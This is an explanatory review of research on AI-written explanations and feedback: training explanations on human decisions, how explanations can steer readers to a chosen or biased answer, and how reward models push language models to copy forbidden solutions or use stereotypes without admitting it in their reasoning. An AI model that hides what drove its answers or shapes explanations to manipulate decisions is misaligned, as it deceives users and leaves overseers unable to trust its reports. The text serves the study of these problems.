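The researchers trained two more versions of the generator. One learned from decisions made by a language model instead of people. The other wrote an explanation followed by its own verdict, and was rewarded when the verdict was right. They also tested two versions without training, one of which was prompted with examples of explanations that had helped or misled readers.

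In the final experiment, 1,277 people made 14,789 decisions about 678 new texts. Each person saw the texts either alone or with the same kind of explanation throughout. The table gives the estimated percentage of correct decisions, adjusted for differences between people and between texts.

| What readers saw with the text | All texts | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations trained on people's decisions | 63.8 | 66.7 | 60.8 |
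| Explanations trained on simulated decisions | 55.2 | 61.9 | 48.3 |
| Explanations from a model rewarded for its own correct verdicts | 54.7 | 61.1 | 48.2 |
| Explanations trained on people's preferences | 54.0 | 62.9 | 44.9 |
| Untrained model with examples in its prompt | 53.1 | 63.3 | 42.6 |
| Untrained model | 51.2 | 59.9 | 42.4 |
| Nothing | 50.2 | 55.0 | 45.4 |

Readers given explanations trained on people's preferences were almost ten points less accurate than readers given explanations trained on people's decisions. The preference-trained explanations helped readers recognise human writing, but on AI-written texts these readers did no better than people with no explanation. Only the decision-trained explanations raised accuracy on AI-written texts above 50%.

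The groups were unequal, with 325 people seeing decision-trained explanations and 97 seeing preference-trained ones. The website also did not offer all seven conditions at the same time, so random assignment cannot rule out differences between people who visited in different periods. The main gap is large enough that neither problem is likely to explain all of it. The differences between the weaker kinds of explanation are too small to rank them with confidence.

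The method also worked on a second task, in which people read a short speech from the US Congress and judged whether the speaker was a Democrat or a Republican. The researchers trained a new simulator on 11,615 decisions and tested the resulting explanations on 300 new speeches, with 480 people making 4,787 decisions. Readers were right 61.7% of the time with decision-trained explanations, 51.2% with explanations from an untrained model that had examples in its prompt, and 50.7% with the speech alone. This experiment did not test preference-trained explanations, so only the first task directly compares training on preferences with training on decisions.

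### Why preferences failed

The preference data contained almost no information about which explanations pointed to the right answer. Shu and colleagues looked at pairs of explanations for AI-written texts where one suggested an AI author and the other a human author. People preferred the one that suggested an AI author only 50.8% of the time. This is unsurprising, since someone who cannot tell who wrote a text will probably not know which explanation is misleading.

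Length had more influence. When one explanation was more than 50 words longer than the other, people chose the longer one 58.7% of the time, but smaller differences had little effect. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, however, people tended to prefer shorter plans. The features people find attractive seem to vary between tasks, so correcting for one known bias, such as length, may not be enough to make preferences a good guide to usefulness.

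The explanations were also biased towards human authorship, and preference training did not remove this bias. In one AI-written post, a supposed student needed help with a computing project and mentioned a scholarship that depended on good grades. The decision-trained explanation called the scholarship an "emotionally calibrated" appeal, while the preference-trained explanation called it a personal motive rarely found in synthetic text. Both cited a real detail of the post, but the second encouraged readers to conclude wrongly that a human wrote it.

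According to an LLM judge, 81.4% of the decision-trained explanations for AI-written texts pointed towards an AI author, compared with less than 40% for every other kind of explanation. These percentages are approximate because the judge relied partly on word lists that the researchers had drawn from a sample of the same explanations.

The comparison with RLHF changes two things at once, because the decision-based reward uses both readers' behaviour and the correct answer, while the preference-based reward uses neither. Using the correct answer alone was not enough, since the model rewarded for its own correct verdicts also wrote explanations that helped readers much less. But the experiment did not test how well preferences would work if raters knew who had written each text before they chose.

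### Language models in place of readers

Shu and colleagues trained one version on simulated decisions to test whether developers could avoid collecting human ones. They gave Qwen 3.6 the same texts and explanations as the volunteers and had it make the same number of decisions. It was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% for people. They then repeated the training procedure with Qwen's decisions in place of the human ones. The resulting explanations brought readers to 55.2% accuracy, more than eight points lower than with the version trained on human decisions.

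The researchers suggest that the language model could already recognise AI writing. If so, it could often answer correctly whatever the explanation said, and its decisions would be weak evidence of which explanations help someone who lacks that ability. A model standing in for a reader needs to make the same mistakes as the reader, so a more capable model may be a worse substitute.

Other experiments also found that language models are unreliable substitutes for people. Balepur and colleagues tested whether an AI agent's success with a plan predicted which plan would help people. The agent's success identified the more helpful plan for 57% of maths questions and 63% of trivia questions. Six reward models, meant to predict how helpful people would find each plan, identified the more helpful plan 51% to 60% of the time.

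Models can react to an explanation in the opposite way from people. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against possible answers to common-sense questions. People and 17 language models then rated how plausible each answer was on a five-point scale. An argument for the correct answer raised the models' average ratings by between 0.25 and 0.42 points, but lowered people's by 0.26 on one set of questions and 0.44 on the other. The researchers suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people wonder whether it is in doubt. However, the human ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the two groups of raters could have contributed to the drop.

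The decision simulator also stands in for readers, and its predictions were least accurate for the explanations trained against it. It predicted that readers of these decision-trained explanations would be right 71.2% of the time, but their unadjusted accuracy was 63.7%. For the preference-trained explanations, it predicted 51.4% and readers reached 54.3%. The gap for the decision-trained explanations looks like overoptimisation. Their readers were still right well above the rate of the other groups, but longer training could widen the gap. A developer would then need new decisions from people who had read the newer explanations.

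### Hints that work like verdicts

The decision-trained explanations may help mostly by suggesting which answer to choose. In the first round of data collection, people correctly identified AI-written texts 65.3% of the time when the explanation suggested an AI author and 37.3% of the time when it suggested a human one. At those rates, if 81.4% of explanations suggest an AI author and the rest a human one, accuracy would be about 60%, close to the actual 60.8%. Suggesting the correct author more often is therefore enough to account for the whole gain on AI-written texts, even if the explanations are no better at teaching people to judge a text.

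As in the FeedbackQA test, no group of readers saw only the model's verdict. Shu and colleagues left verdicts out of the explanations because readers tend to anchor on verdicts. Yet readers may take a phrase such as "neatly balanced emotional contrasts" to mean much the same as "AI". The same post could equally contain "informal emotive language", and the description readers see depends on what the generator has learned to emphasise.

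For this task, a verdict might also have been more useful than an explanation. The version of the model rewarded for correct verdicts identified the author 85.6% of the time, so readers who accepted its verdicts would have done far better than the 63.8% readers achieved with the best explanations. Explanations make more sense when a person has to take responsibility for the decision or knows something the model does not. Neither experiment tested a case in which readers had relevant information of their own.

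Training on decisions also requires a known correct answer for every example. For the FeedbackQA passage about pilots, someone familiar with the entry rules could supply one. Many decisions that people want help with, such as which job to take or which of two essays is better, have no answer that developers could use in the reward. Developers can still collect preferences in these cases, which is one reason they rely on them.

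The reward, like decision utility itself, takes no account of faithfulness.

### Steering readers to a chosen answer

The mathematics does not require s to be the true answer. A developer could set s to any answer and train explanations that lead readers to it.

Readers would be vulnerable to this, because plausible arguments can shift their judgement even on everyday matters. In the experiment by Palta and colleagues, an argument for a wrong answer raised people's ratings of it by almost half a point on both sets of questions. An argument against the right answer lowered its rating by 1.39 points on one set and 1.08 on the other. On the first set, a right answer with an argument against it averaged 2.72, lower than the 2.81 for a wrong answer with an argument for it. The arguments added no evidence about the situation and only mentioned possible circumstances, such as a bedroom being too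 crowded for someone to listen to the radio in private.

A false verdict can also do more harm when a false explanation accompanies it. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) before and after feedback from an AI. Wrongly labelling a false news headline as true raised belief in it by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. Wrongly labelling a true headline as false lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding a deceptive explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

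Deceptive explanations of headlines also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may be partly because people whose first rating was already close to the truth could not change it much in response to honest feedback. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly less affected. Deceptive explanations of false headlines were less convincing when their conclusion did not follow from the facts they gave, so checking the logic may offer some protection.

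Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, showed that a model of human decisions can be used to steer people deliberately. The four tasks in their study included predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year and whether a defendant would reoffend. An AI gave participants a prediction and a numerical explanation of how much each feature, such as age or occupation, counted for or against that prediction.

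The researchers trained a small neural network to predict people's decisions from the case, the AI's prediction and the explanation. They then adjusted the numbers in the explanation step by step to make a chosen decision more likely. The only other requirement was that the sum of the numbers still supported the AI's prediction.

One version was meant to bias people's decisions. In one task, it steered participants towards predicting high incomes for men and low incomes for women. In another, it steered them towards predicting that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. In both tasks, the gap in false positive rates between the groups was significantly larger than with standard explanations, although everyone received the same AI predictions. A third task, detecting bias in text, showed a significant effect on false negatives, while the effect in the fourth, detecting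 toxic text, was only marginal.

Participants rated the manipulated explanations as no less transparent, useful or trustworthy than the standard ones. A developer who monitored only users' opinions of the explanations would probably have missed the manipulation.

Li and Yin also used the technique to help people, by steering participants towards the answer most likely to be right according to a separate method that combined human and AI judgements. Accuracy improved significantly in three of the four tasks. But these explanations, like the harmful ones, started from random numbers, and the researchers adjusted them without access to the AI model, so they did not describe how the AI had reached its predictions.

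## How rewards for good answers can make stated reasons less faithful

Developers often reward a model's whole response, including the reasoning it writes before the answer. A rater or reward model can check whether the answer is right and whether the reasoning looks proper, but has no access to the process that produced the answer. Training can therefore favour a false account of that process over a true one, even if nobody intended this.

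### How the conflict arises

Suppose a prompt contains a maths problem, its solution and an instruction not to use the solution. The generator could solve the problem itself, copy the solution and say so, or copy the solution and write a derivation that doesn't mention it. Suppose the reward model gives 2 points for a correct answer and deducts 1 if the response admits breaking the instruction. If the generator can solve 57% of such problems unaided, doing so earns 1.14 points on average. Copying openly earns 1 point and copying silently earns 2, so training pushes the generator towards silent copying.

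Both parts of this reward are reasonable, since developers want models to answer correctly and follow instructions. But a response that copies an answer without saying so can look exactly like an honest solution, so even a reward model that scored every text perfectly would give both the same score.

In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) checked that real reward models create this incentive. They had a language model write three responses to each of 200 maths problems: a wrong one, a correct one with an admission that the model had used the supplied solution, and a correct one without this admission. When the prompt forbade using the solution, a 27-billion-parameter reward model gave correct responses lower scores on average if they included the admission. When the prompt did not forbid it, correct responses scored highly with or without the admission.

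### Two forbidden cues

The main experiments used two tasks. In both, the prompt contained a cue, meaning information that points towards a particular answer, and an instruction not to rely on it.

The first task used multiple-choice algebra problems. Each prompt included a "math book" with three problems and two solutions, one of which was for the problem the model had to answer. In the second task, the model filled a gap in a sentence with a male or female pronoun. For example, one sentence was about a client who had heard good things about a toolmaker's service, and the model had to choose between "his" and "her". The cue in this task was the profession, and the model was instructed not to rely on gender stereotypes about jobs.

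To measure how much the model relied on the cue, Ferreira and colleagues asked the same questions without it, replacing the solution with one to an unrelated problem and the profession with a neutral word such as "person". If the model then solves fewer problems or makes fewer stereotyped choices, the cue was influencing its answers. If its stated reasoning reflects this influence, the model should acknowledge the influence correspondingly more often when the cue is present.

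An LLM judge looked for the admissions. It agreed with human labels 95% of the time on the maths task but only 79% on the pronoun task, where it tended to find admissions that were not there.

The generator, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, used the cues before the researchers applied any reward. When it always chose the most probable next token, it solved 74.8% of the maths problems with the solution present and 56.7% without it. Only 1.6% of its responses mentioned using the solution.

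### Picking the best of 16

The researchers first used the reward without any training, through best-of-N selection with 16 candidates. The table shows the results with the 27-billion-parameter reward model as percentages of test questions.

| | Maths: correct | Maths: admits using the solution | Pronouns: stereotyped | Pronouns: admits using the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response, cue removed | 56.4 | 0.1 | 49.1 | 9.8 |
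| One response, cue present | 75.2 | 2.7 | 56.7 | 23.3 |
| Best of 16, cue removed | 78.6 | 0.0 | 51.5 | 8.1 |
| Best of 16, cue present | 93.6 | 1.7 | 72.4 | 30.3 |

With the solution in the prompt, selection raised maths accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while admissions of using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Accuracy rose even more without the solution, because the reward model is good at recognising correct answers. Including the solution therefore added less to accuracy after selection (15.0 points) than before (18.8 points). The maths result shows that selection kept responses that used the solution without saying so, but not that it increased their reliance on it.

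The pronoun result is better evidence of increased reliance. Selection barely changed the rate of stereotyped choices when the profession was absent, but raised it by almost 16 points when the profession was present. The cue's effect grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points. Admissions rose by only 7 points, and some of those may be errors by the judge.

Ferreira and colleagues also assessed individual responses. They counted a response as unfaithful if the model gave the answer the cue points to without stating that it used the cue, and gave a different answer when the cue was removed. The share of unfaithful responses rose steadily with the number of candidates, in both tasks and with both reward models. However, this count compares the best of 16 responses with the cue to a random response without it, so some responses will count as unfaithful only because selection found a better answer.

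### Training on the reward

The training experiments avoid that problem because the same trained generator answers with and without the cue. For each prompt, the researchers sampled ten responses and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a pair for DPO. They made eight comparisons with the untrained generator, covering every combination of two tasks, two reward models and two ways of choosing an answer (the single most probable response, or the majority answer among 16 samples).

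In seven of the eight comparisons, the cue had a larger effect on the answers after training, while its effect on admissions grew by less or shrank. The largest change in the most probable response came on the pronoun task with the larger reward model. The cue's effect on stereotyped choices rose from 4.8 points to 17.6, while its effect on admissions rose from 12.1 to 16.7. On the maths task with the same reward model, the cue's effect on accuracy rose from 18.1 points to 23.9. Admissions more than doubled, but the model still acknowledged the solution in only 4.3% of responses. A smaller Llama model with 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern in seven of eight comparisons.

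Counting individual responses gives a slightly less one-sided result. Training increased the share of unfaithful responses in six of the eight comparisons and reduced it in two, both on the pronoun task with the smaller reward model. The amount of harm seems to depend on which reward model is used.

### Telling the reward model what changed the answer

The remedy that Ferreira and colleagues propose gives the reward model the information it lacks:

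1. The generator answers the prompt.
2. Developers remove the cue, and the generator answers again.
3. If the two answers differ, developers add a sentence to the first response, such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK."
4. The reward model scores the response with the added sentence.

In the simple version, any difference between the answers triggers the sentence. The stricter version also requires that the cue points to the first answer and not the second. The simple version needs no answer key but makes more mistakes, because a generator that samples its words at random can change its answer, for example from right to wrong, for reasons unrelated to the cue.

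In best-of-16 selection, the stricter version lowered maths accuracy from 93.6% to 87.5%. Lower accuracy is better here because the aim is to return the model to the 78.6% it reached without the solution. The stricter version closed 41% of the gap in maths and 71% on the pronoun task, while the simple version closed only 9% and 32%. Adding the sentence to every response had little effect, so the improvement came from knowing which responses depended on the cue.

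The next table gives the percentage of unfaithful responses after DPO training, using the single most probable response to each question.

| Reward used in training | Maths, 8B reward model | Maths, 27B reward model | Pronouns, 8B reward model | Pronouns, 27B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.8 | 24.8 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reward | 25.7 | 27.2 | 13.2 | 20.8 |
| With the simple remedy | 24.5 | 28.3 | 8.0 | 10.7 |
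| With the stricter remedy | 22.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 12.3 |

The remedy cut unfaithful responses by about 40 to 50% on the pronoun task, but by less than four points on the maths task, where the simple version sometimes made things worse. When the researchers instead took the majority answer of 16 samples, every version of training raised the number of unfaithful maths responses above its level before training.

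The remedy also works mainly by discouraging the model from using the cue, rather than by encouraging it to admit doing so. Developers add the same sentence whether or not the response already admits using the cue, so admitting it earns no advantage. In best-of-16 selection, the stricter version left admissions almost unchanged, at 1.8% for maths and 29.0% for pronouns. If a prompt allowed the model to use the solution, the added sentence would probably carry little penalty, and the remedy would have little effect.

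Developers must also know which cue to look for and be able to remove it without changing anything else that matters. This is easy for a solution the researchers planted themselves, but much harder for a subtle bias or a shortcut nobody has noticed. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that a language model could find and remove sensitive details automatically, using a list that developers draw up in advance. In a small test of transfer, they gave the generators trained on maths 300 software questions with the same kind of forbidden solution. The stricter version reduced the cue's effect in three of four comparisons, by about two points each.

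### When the prompt does not forbid the cue

In these experiments, the instruction encouraged the reward model to score admissions lower. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found some evidence that admissions can lower the reward even without such an instruction.

Researchers added cues to general knowledge questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. They collected cases where a model switched to the suggested answer. For each case, they sampled more responses until they had one that described the cue's influence and one that did not. Both responses gave the same answer, so a reward based only on the answer would score them equally. GPT-4o, used as a reward model, rated each response from 0 to 10 for how well it followed the user's instructions.

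Excluding ties, GPT-4o gave the response that didn't mention the cue the higher score in 63% to 71% of pairs, depending on which model wrote them. Some prompts included a warning not to be biased by the cue, which could explain part of the preference. But the preference was also strong for two cues that came with no warning, the professor's opinion and a black square beside one option.

Chua and Evans suggest that a reward model may treat a real admission as a hallucination, because it has no information that the answer changed. Raters may also prefer tidy reasoning to visible hesitation. Length could matter as well, since choosing the shorter response in each pair would have selected the one without an admission 69% to 82% of the time.

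This experiment is less direct than the one by Ferreira and colleagues, because GPT-4o was following a short prompt, had not been trained as a reward model, and its scores were not used to train a generator. DeepSeek-R1, which its developers trained mainly with rewards for correct final answers, described the professor's influence in 59% of the cases where it switched, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's ordinary chat model. Chua and Evans suggest that the result of their experiment may explain this difference, but the two models also differ in many other ways, including how much reasoning they write.

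### Rewarding faithfulness directly

Instead of warning a reward model about a cue, developers can reward explanations for being accurate about it. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, insert a word or phrase into a question and check whether the model's answer changes. One of their examples asks why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, to be helpful or to take credit. Suppose that adding "secretly" changes the model's answer from the first to the second. A faithful explanation should then mention the word. If the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave it out. The reward is

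r = 1 if M = I, and 0 otherwise

where I is 1 if the insertion changed the answer, and M is 1 if the explanation mentions it. The insertion changes the answer in exactly half of the training examples, so a model that always mentions it, or never does, earns only 0.5 on average.

The researchers trained two models of 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. The correlation between I and M was close to zero at first. For inserted words, it rose to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. For phrases that suggest an answer, such as a teacher's opinion, the paper reports 0.66 and 0.61. It gives the same two figures for a different experiment, in which the models only had to answer yes or no to whether the phrase had mattered, so one pair may be a copying error.

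In the yes-or-no experiment, models learned to predict whether an insertion had changed their answer, but still did not mention it when they explained their answers.

The training carried over to new question sets, but only weakly to new kinds of cue. When trained on single words, Llama reached a correlation of 0.18 on suggestive phrases. Training it on phrases did not help with words, and Qwen's training did not transfer in either direction.

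Cheah and colleagues labelled the insertions as mattering or not just once, using the untrained model. Training can change a model's answers, so an insertion that mattered before training may not matter afterwards. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the final tests used the trained model's decisions or the original ones. If they used the original ones, the scores do not directly show whether the trained model's explanations are true of its own decisions.

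In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward reasoning that helps another model, the simulator, predict what the generator would do in a different situation. For example, when the prompt contains the professor's opinion, the simulator reads the generator's reasoning and predicts its answer without that opinion. Reasoning such as "A seems right, but the professor chose B" makes this easy. When the reasoning misleads the simulator, the generator rewrites it to state how the opinion influenced its answer, and training favours the new version over the old.

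The method does not try to stop the model from deferring to professors, only to make the deference visible. For gpt-oss-120b, it improved the detection of cue influence by 35 points on a measure that combines two rates:

√(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

A model that blamed the professor every time would score 0, because the simulator would clear none of the uninfluenced answers.

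The simulator's accuracy improved by only 2 points on more general changes to a question, such as asking about "least" instead of "most". The gains also did not extend to cues against an answer rather than for one. Much of what the model learned may therefore be a habit of reporting one familiar kind of influence.

### Whether one kind of faithfulness brings others

Whether a model admits using a cue is only one measure of faithfulness. Other measures test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. Researchers cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake into it or replace the reasoning with dots, and expect the answer to change if the reasoning mattered. If they only paraphrase the reasoning, the answer should stay the same. Researchers can also train the model to forget the knowledge behind one step and check whether the answer changes.

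In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to do well on one measure of faithfulness and then tested them on the others. They sampled several chains of reasoning for each question and scored them on the chosen measure. They then trained three models on the best chains, either by imitation or by DPO with the worst chains as the rejected texts.

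Among the four tests that alter the written reasoning, training on one improved another in 45 of 72 cases on a science dataset and 51 of 72 on a logic dataset, which is better than chance but far from reliable. But training a model to react to inserted mistakes lowered its paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases, perhaps because it became more sensitive to any change in wording.

Training on the forgetting test improved scores on the other measures more consistently, in 47 of 55 cases. The gains were small, averaging 0.020 across all measures with DPO and 0.013 with imitation, on scales one or two points wide. They did not require lower accuracy, which rose on the science questions and hardly changed on the logic questions.

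Sun and colleagues did not measure whether models admit to using cues, because the results depend heavily on what researchers count as an admission. Their experiment therefore cannot show whether a model that relies more on its written reasoning would also be more open about a forbidden solution.

### Silence about a cue

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to judging faithfulness only by whether a model admits using a cue. They accept that admissions are a useful measure of what a model reports, but not that omitting a cue proves an explanation unfaithful. Written reasoning condenses a very large calculation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out, and an explanation that doesn't mention a cue may be incomplete without being false.

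They first reproduced the usual result. When a hint changed the answers of three small models, at least 80% of the explanations did not acknowledge it. They then ran other tests on these apparently unfaithful explanations. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. According to the forgetting test, at least half of the explanations from one Llama model contained a step that mattered to the answer.

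Models were also more likely to acknowledge the hint at least once when given more attempts. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 responses acknowledged it was close to 90% for one model, but below 50% for the other two. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the failure to mention hints was due to incomplete explanations. Extra attempts made little difference, however, when the hint was hidden in the prompt's formatting or marked by black squares. Users also normally see only one response, and the results from Chua and Evans suggest that a reward model choosing that response will tend to favour one that doesn't mention the hint.

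Their last test asks whether reasoning that never mentions the hint still carries its effect. Let x be the question without the hint, c the reasoning the model writes for it, and cₕ the reasoning it writes when the hint is present. The indirect effect of the hint is the average of

p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

where p is the probability of the hinted answer. The hint is absent from both prompts, so any difference must come from the reasoning. With the professor's opinion as the hint, the effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every dataset, even though cₕ did not mention the professor. The model was therefore not just attaching a story to an answer it had already fixed.

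This shows that the reasoning influenced the answer, but not that it accurately described where the answer came from. If a model argued only for option B because a professor prefers B, its argument would also raise the probability of B. A reader would learn which arguments led to the answer but not why the model chose them. In the forbidden-solution task, an invented derivation could pass the same test while hiding the copying.

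The judge that Zaman and Srivastava used was also weak. Only 36% of the admissions it reported were real, and it found 31% of the real ones. They repeated two of their tests on explanations that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions did not change.

### How much an admission rate can show

How often newer models admit to using a cue varies greatly with how they receive it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues ...*, tested 15 open-weight models on questions where the prompt revealed the user's leanings, for instance on politics. They counted an admission only when the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to those leanings. This is a stricter standard than naming the cue, because reasoning can mention that a user is conservative without saying that this shaped the answer.

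All 15 models stated the decision more often when the information was in the user's message than when a tool, such as an email search, returned the same text. The difference was 8 to 77 percentage points. All of them also stated it more often when the text summarised the user's views than when the model had to infer them from raw emails or notes. A single admission rate for a model therefore means little without a description of the cue. The rate also depends on the judge. A second judge found more such statements for every model, although it confirmed both patterns.

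Gema and colleagues also tested whether incomplete reasoning is still useful to someone checking a model. They asked two other language models to detect answers that followed the user's leanings, with and without access to the reasoning. Reading the reasoning helped the weaker checker, GPT-4o mini, wherever the cue appeared, but it helped the stronger one, GPT-5.6-Luna, only when the cue was in the user's message. Both checkers did worse in the conditions where models more often followed the cue without saying so.

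Other measures of faithfulness also have weaknesses. An older one counts reasoning as unfaithful if the model gives the same answer without it. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) corrected this measure for models' habit of favouring certain answer letters. They found that accuracy then explained 74% of the variation in it, with more accurate models looking less faithful. A capable model may not need to write out its reasoning to solve an easy question, so an unchanged answer is little evidence of whether the reasoning it does write is faithful.

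### Which claims survive

The low rates at which models acknowledge cues are not enough on their own to show that most written reasoning is unfaithful. Those rates depend on the cue and the judge, and other tests often give conflicting results.

The narrower claim by Ferreira and colleagues is better supported. They used the same tasks and the same judge before and after applying the reward, so a judge that is too strict or too lenient would affect both results. Their prompts also made the cue important to the reader. Someone who has told a model not to copy a solution needs to know if it did, and an explanation that omits this is misleading even if every step in it influenced the answer. The evidence covers two artificial tasks and two small generators, and it is stronger for training than for best-of-16 selection on maths. It shows that preference optimisation can widen the gap between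 what a model uses and what its explanations mention, but not how often this happens in ordinary chat assistants.

Direct training can narrow that gap for the kinds of cue it includes. Nobody has yet shown that it makes a model's explanations more faithful in general, and the weak transfer between cues and between measures is a reason to doubt that it does.

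## Explaining what a model learned from feedback

A model can learn things from feedback that no rater meant to teach it, such as a preference for long passages. Comparisons record which text a rater chose but not why, so researchers have to infer what the feedback rewards from many choices, or from the behaviour of models trained on them.

### Words that nobody asked for

Chat assistants overuse certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) tested whether human feedback could be a cause.

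They first compared two versions of a small Llama model from Meta, from before and after preference optimisation. They gave each version the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 to continue. The adjective "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the earlier version's text and 51.4 times in the later version's. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The later version used 814 words significantly more often than the earlier one, and all but one of these were also more common in its text than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

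The later version had also gone through instruction tuning and safety training, so this comparison cannot show that feedback caused the change. Juzek and Ward therefore tested whether raters like these words. They had the later Llama write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, discarded any that contained notorious words such as "delve", and scored the rest by how many of the newly favoured words they used. They then chose 30 pairs, each a high-scoring and a low-scoring version of the same abstract. The two groups averaged 105 and 104 words, so length could not explain a preference.

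The researchers recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where technology companies often hire raters, and asked which abstract in each pair they preferred overall. After excluding inattentive and hasty participants, the researchers had 4,039 choices. Participants chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

Training can turn a preference this small among raters into a much stronger tendency in a model's output. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 52.4% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. With λ at 0.1 in the DPO formula, the ideal generator multiplies the original odds between two outputs by e^0.96, or about 2.6. If a generator initially wrote the two versions equally often, it would write the one with more of these words 72% of the time after training. Real training only approximates this ideal.

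The evidence for the leaning itself is weaker than it looks. The 52.4% differs significantly from 50% only if all 4,039 choices were independent, but each participant judged up to 20 pairs, so the choices may not have been. Juzek and Ward also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, but they tested its estimate of 52.4% against zero instead of 50%. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%, a difference that chance could plausibly produce.

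The most overused word, "nuanced", also went against the trend. Participants chose the high-scoring version 46.6% of the time when it contained the word, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, and suggest that the word may have stuck out and put people off.

Even if raters prefer such words, the experiment does not show why. They may treat the words as a sign of quality when they skim unfamiliar text, or the words may suit their age group or variety of English.

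### Describing what a dataset rewards

Juzek and Ward started with a suspicion about words. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, present a method that finds patterns in preference data without a list of suspects. It has three steps:

1. A language model converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the method subtracts one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses such numbers as a few active features, then reduces the difference to about four features out of a possible 32.
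2. Another language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses, for example "uses emojis". A further model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results correlate with its values.
3. A regression estimates how the feature relates to raters' choices.

The regression is

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β · z + γ · ℓ)

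where z is the strength of the feature in response A relative to response B, and ℓ is the difference in word count. A positive γ means that raters tended to choose longer responses, whether or not any of them mentioned length. Including ℓ also keeps a preference for length from passing as a preference for something that long responses tend to contain, such as detail.

Only the third step uses raters' choices, so developers can run the first two before paying for any ratings, to check what they could learn from the ratings. For example, if the two responses in each pair are equally polite, the ratings can't show whether people prefer politeness, no matter how many raters there are.

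Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. On average, a short list of readable features achieved about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting choices. Such a list summarized some datasets much better than others. The share was 93% for LMArena, a website where users vote between chatbots' answers, but only 30% for HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic.

Preferences also differ between datasets. On LMArena, headings, lists and bold type raised a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, while refusing a request lowered it by 31. Many of the refused requests were for sexual or harmful content. In HH-RLHF, raters preferred refusals of violent or illegal requests. Developers often mix such datasets, so their models may learn contradictory preferences.

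*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) introduced an earlier method, which compresses preference data into written principles by asking a language model to propose them from individual pairs. Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from each method on five datasets and found that 43 of their own 50 features significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be broader, and none captured LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers.

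### Patterns and reasons

A feature can predict raters' choices without being the reason for them. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Raters were probably objecting to unrequested advice rather than to environmentalism, since 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. For example, when a user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, one response recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the planet.

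"Dislikes sustainability" is therefore probably wrong as an account of the raters' reasons. It is still a useful warning about what a reward model might learn, because a model trained on these choices could penalise any mention of the environment, even in answers to questions about it. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not have caused the choices, but point out that models can still learn from them.

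They also compared the features with reasons that raters wrote in Community Alignment. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 reasons mentioned at least one of the four features active in that pair. For four randomly chosen inactive features, the figure was 33.3%. But the judge was told to ignore direction, so a rater who praised a response's discussion of AI would count as a match for the feature "does not discuss AI". The test also used every active feature, whether or not it predicted the choice. The result shows that the method finds differences people notice, but not why they chose as they did.

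The written reasons are an imperfect standard too. Many are brief, and people often describe their own reasoning inaccurately.

### Testing a reward model by editing text

A reward model can score hundreds of slightly different versions of the same answer, which researchers cannot ask a human rater to do. *RewardExplainer* uses these scores to check its explanations. Given two responses, it proposes a behaviour that may explain the higher score, such as "uses bullet points". A language model then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the first response's score and removing it lowers the second's.

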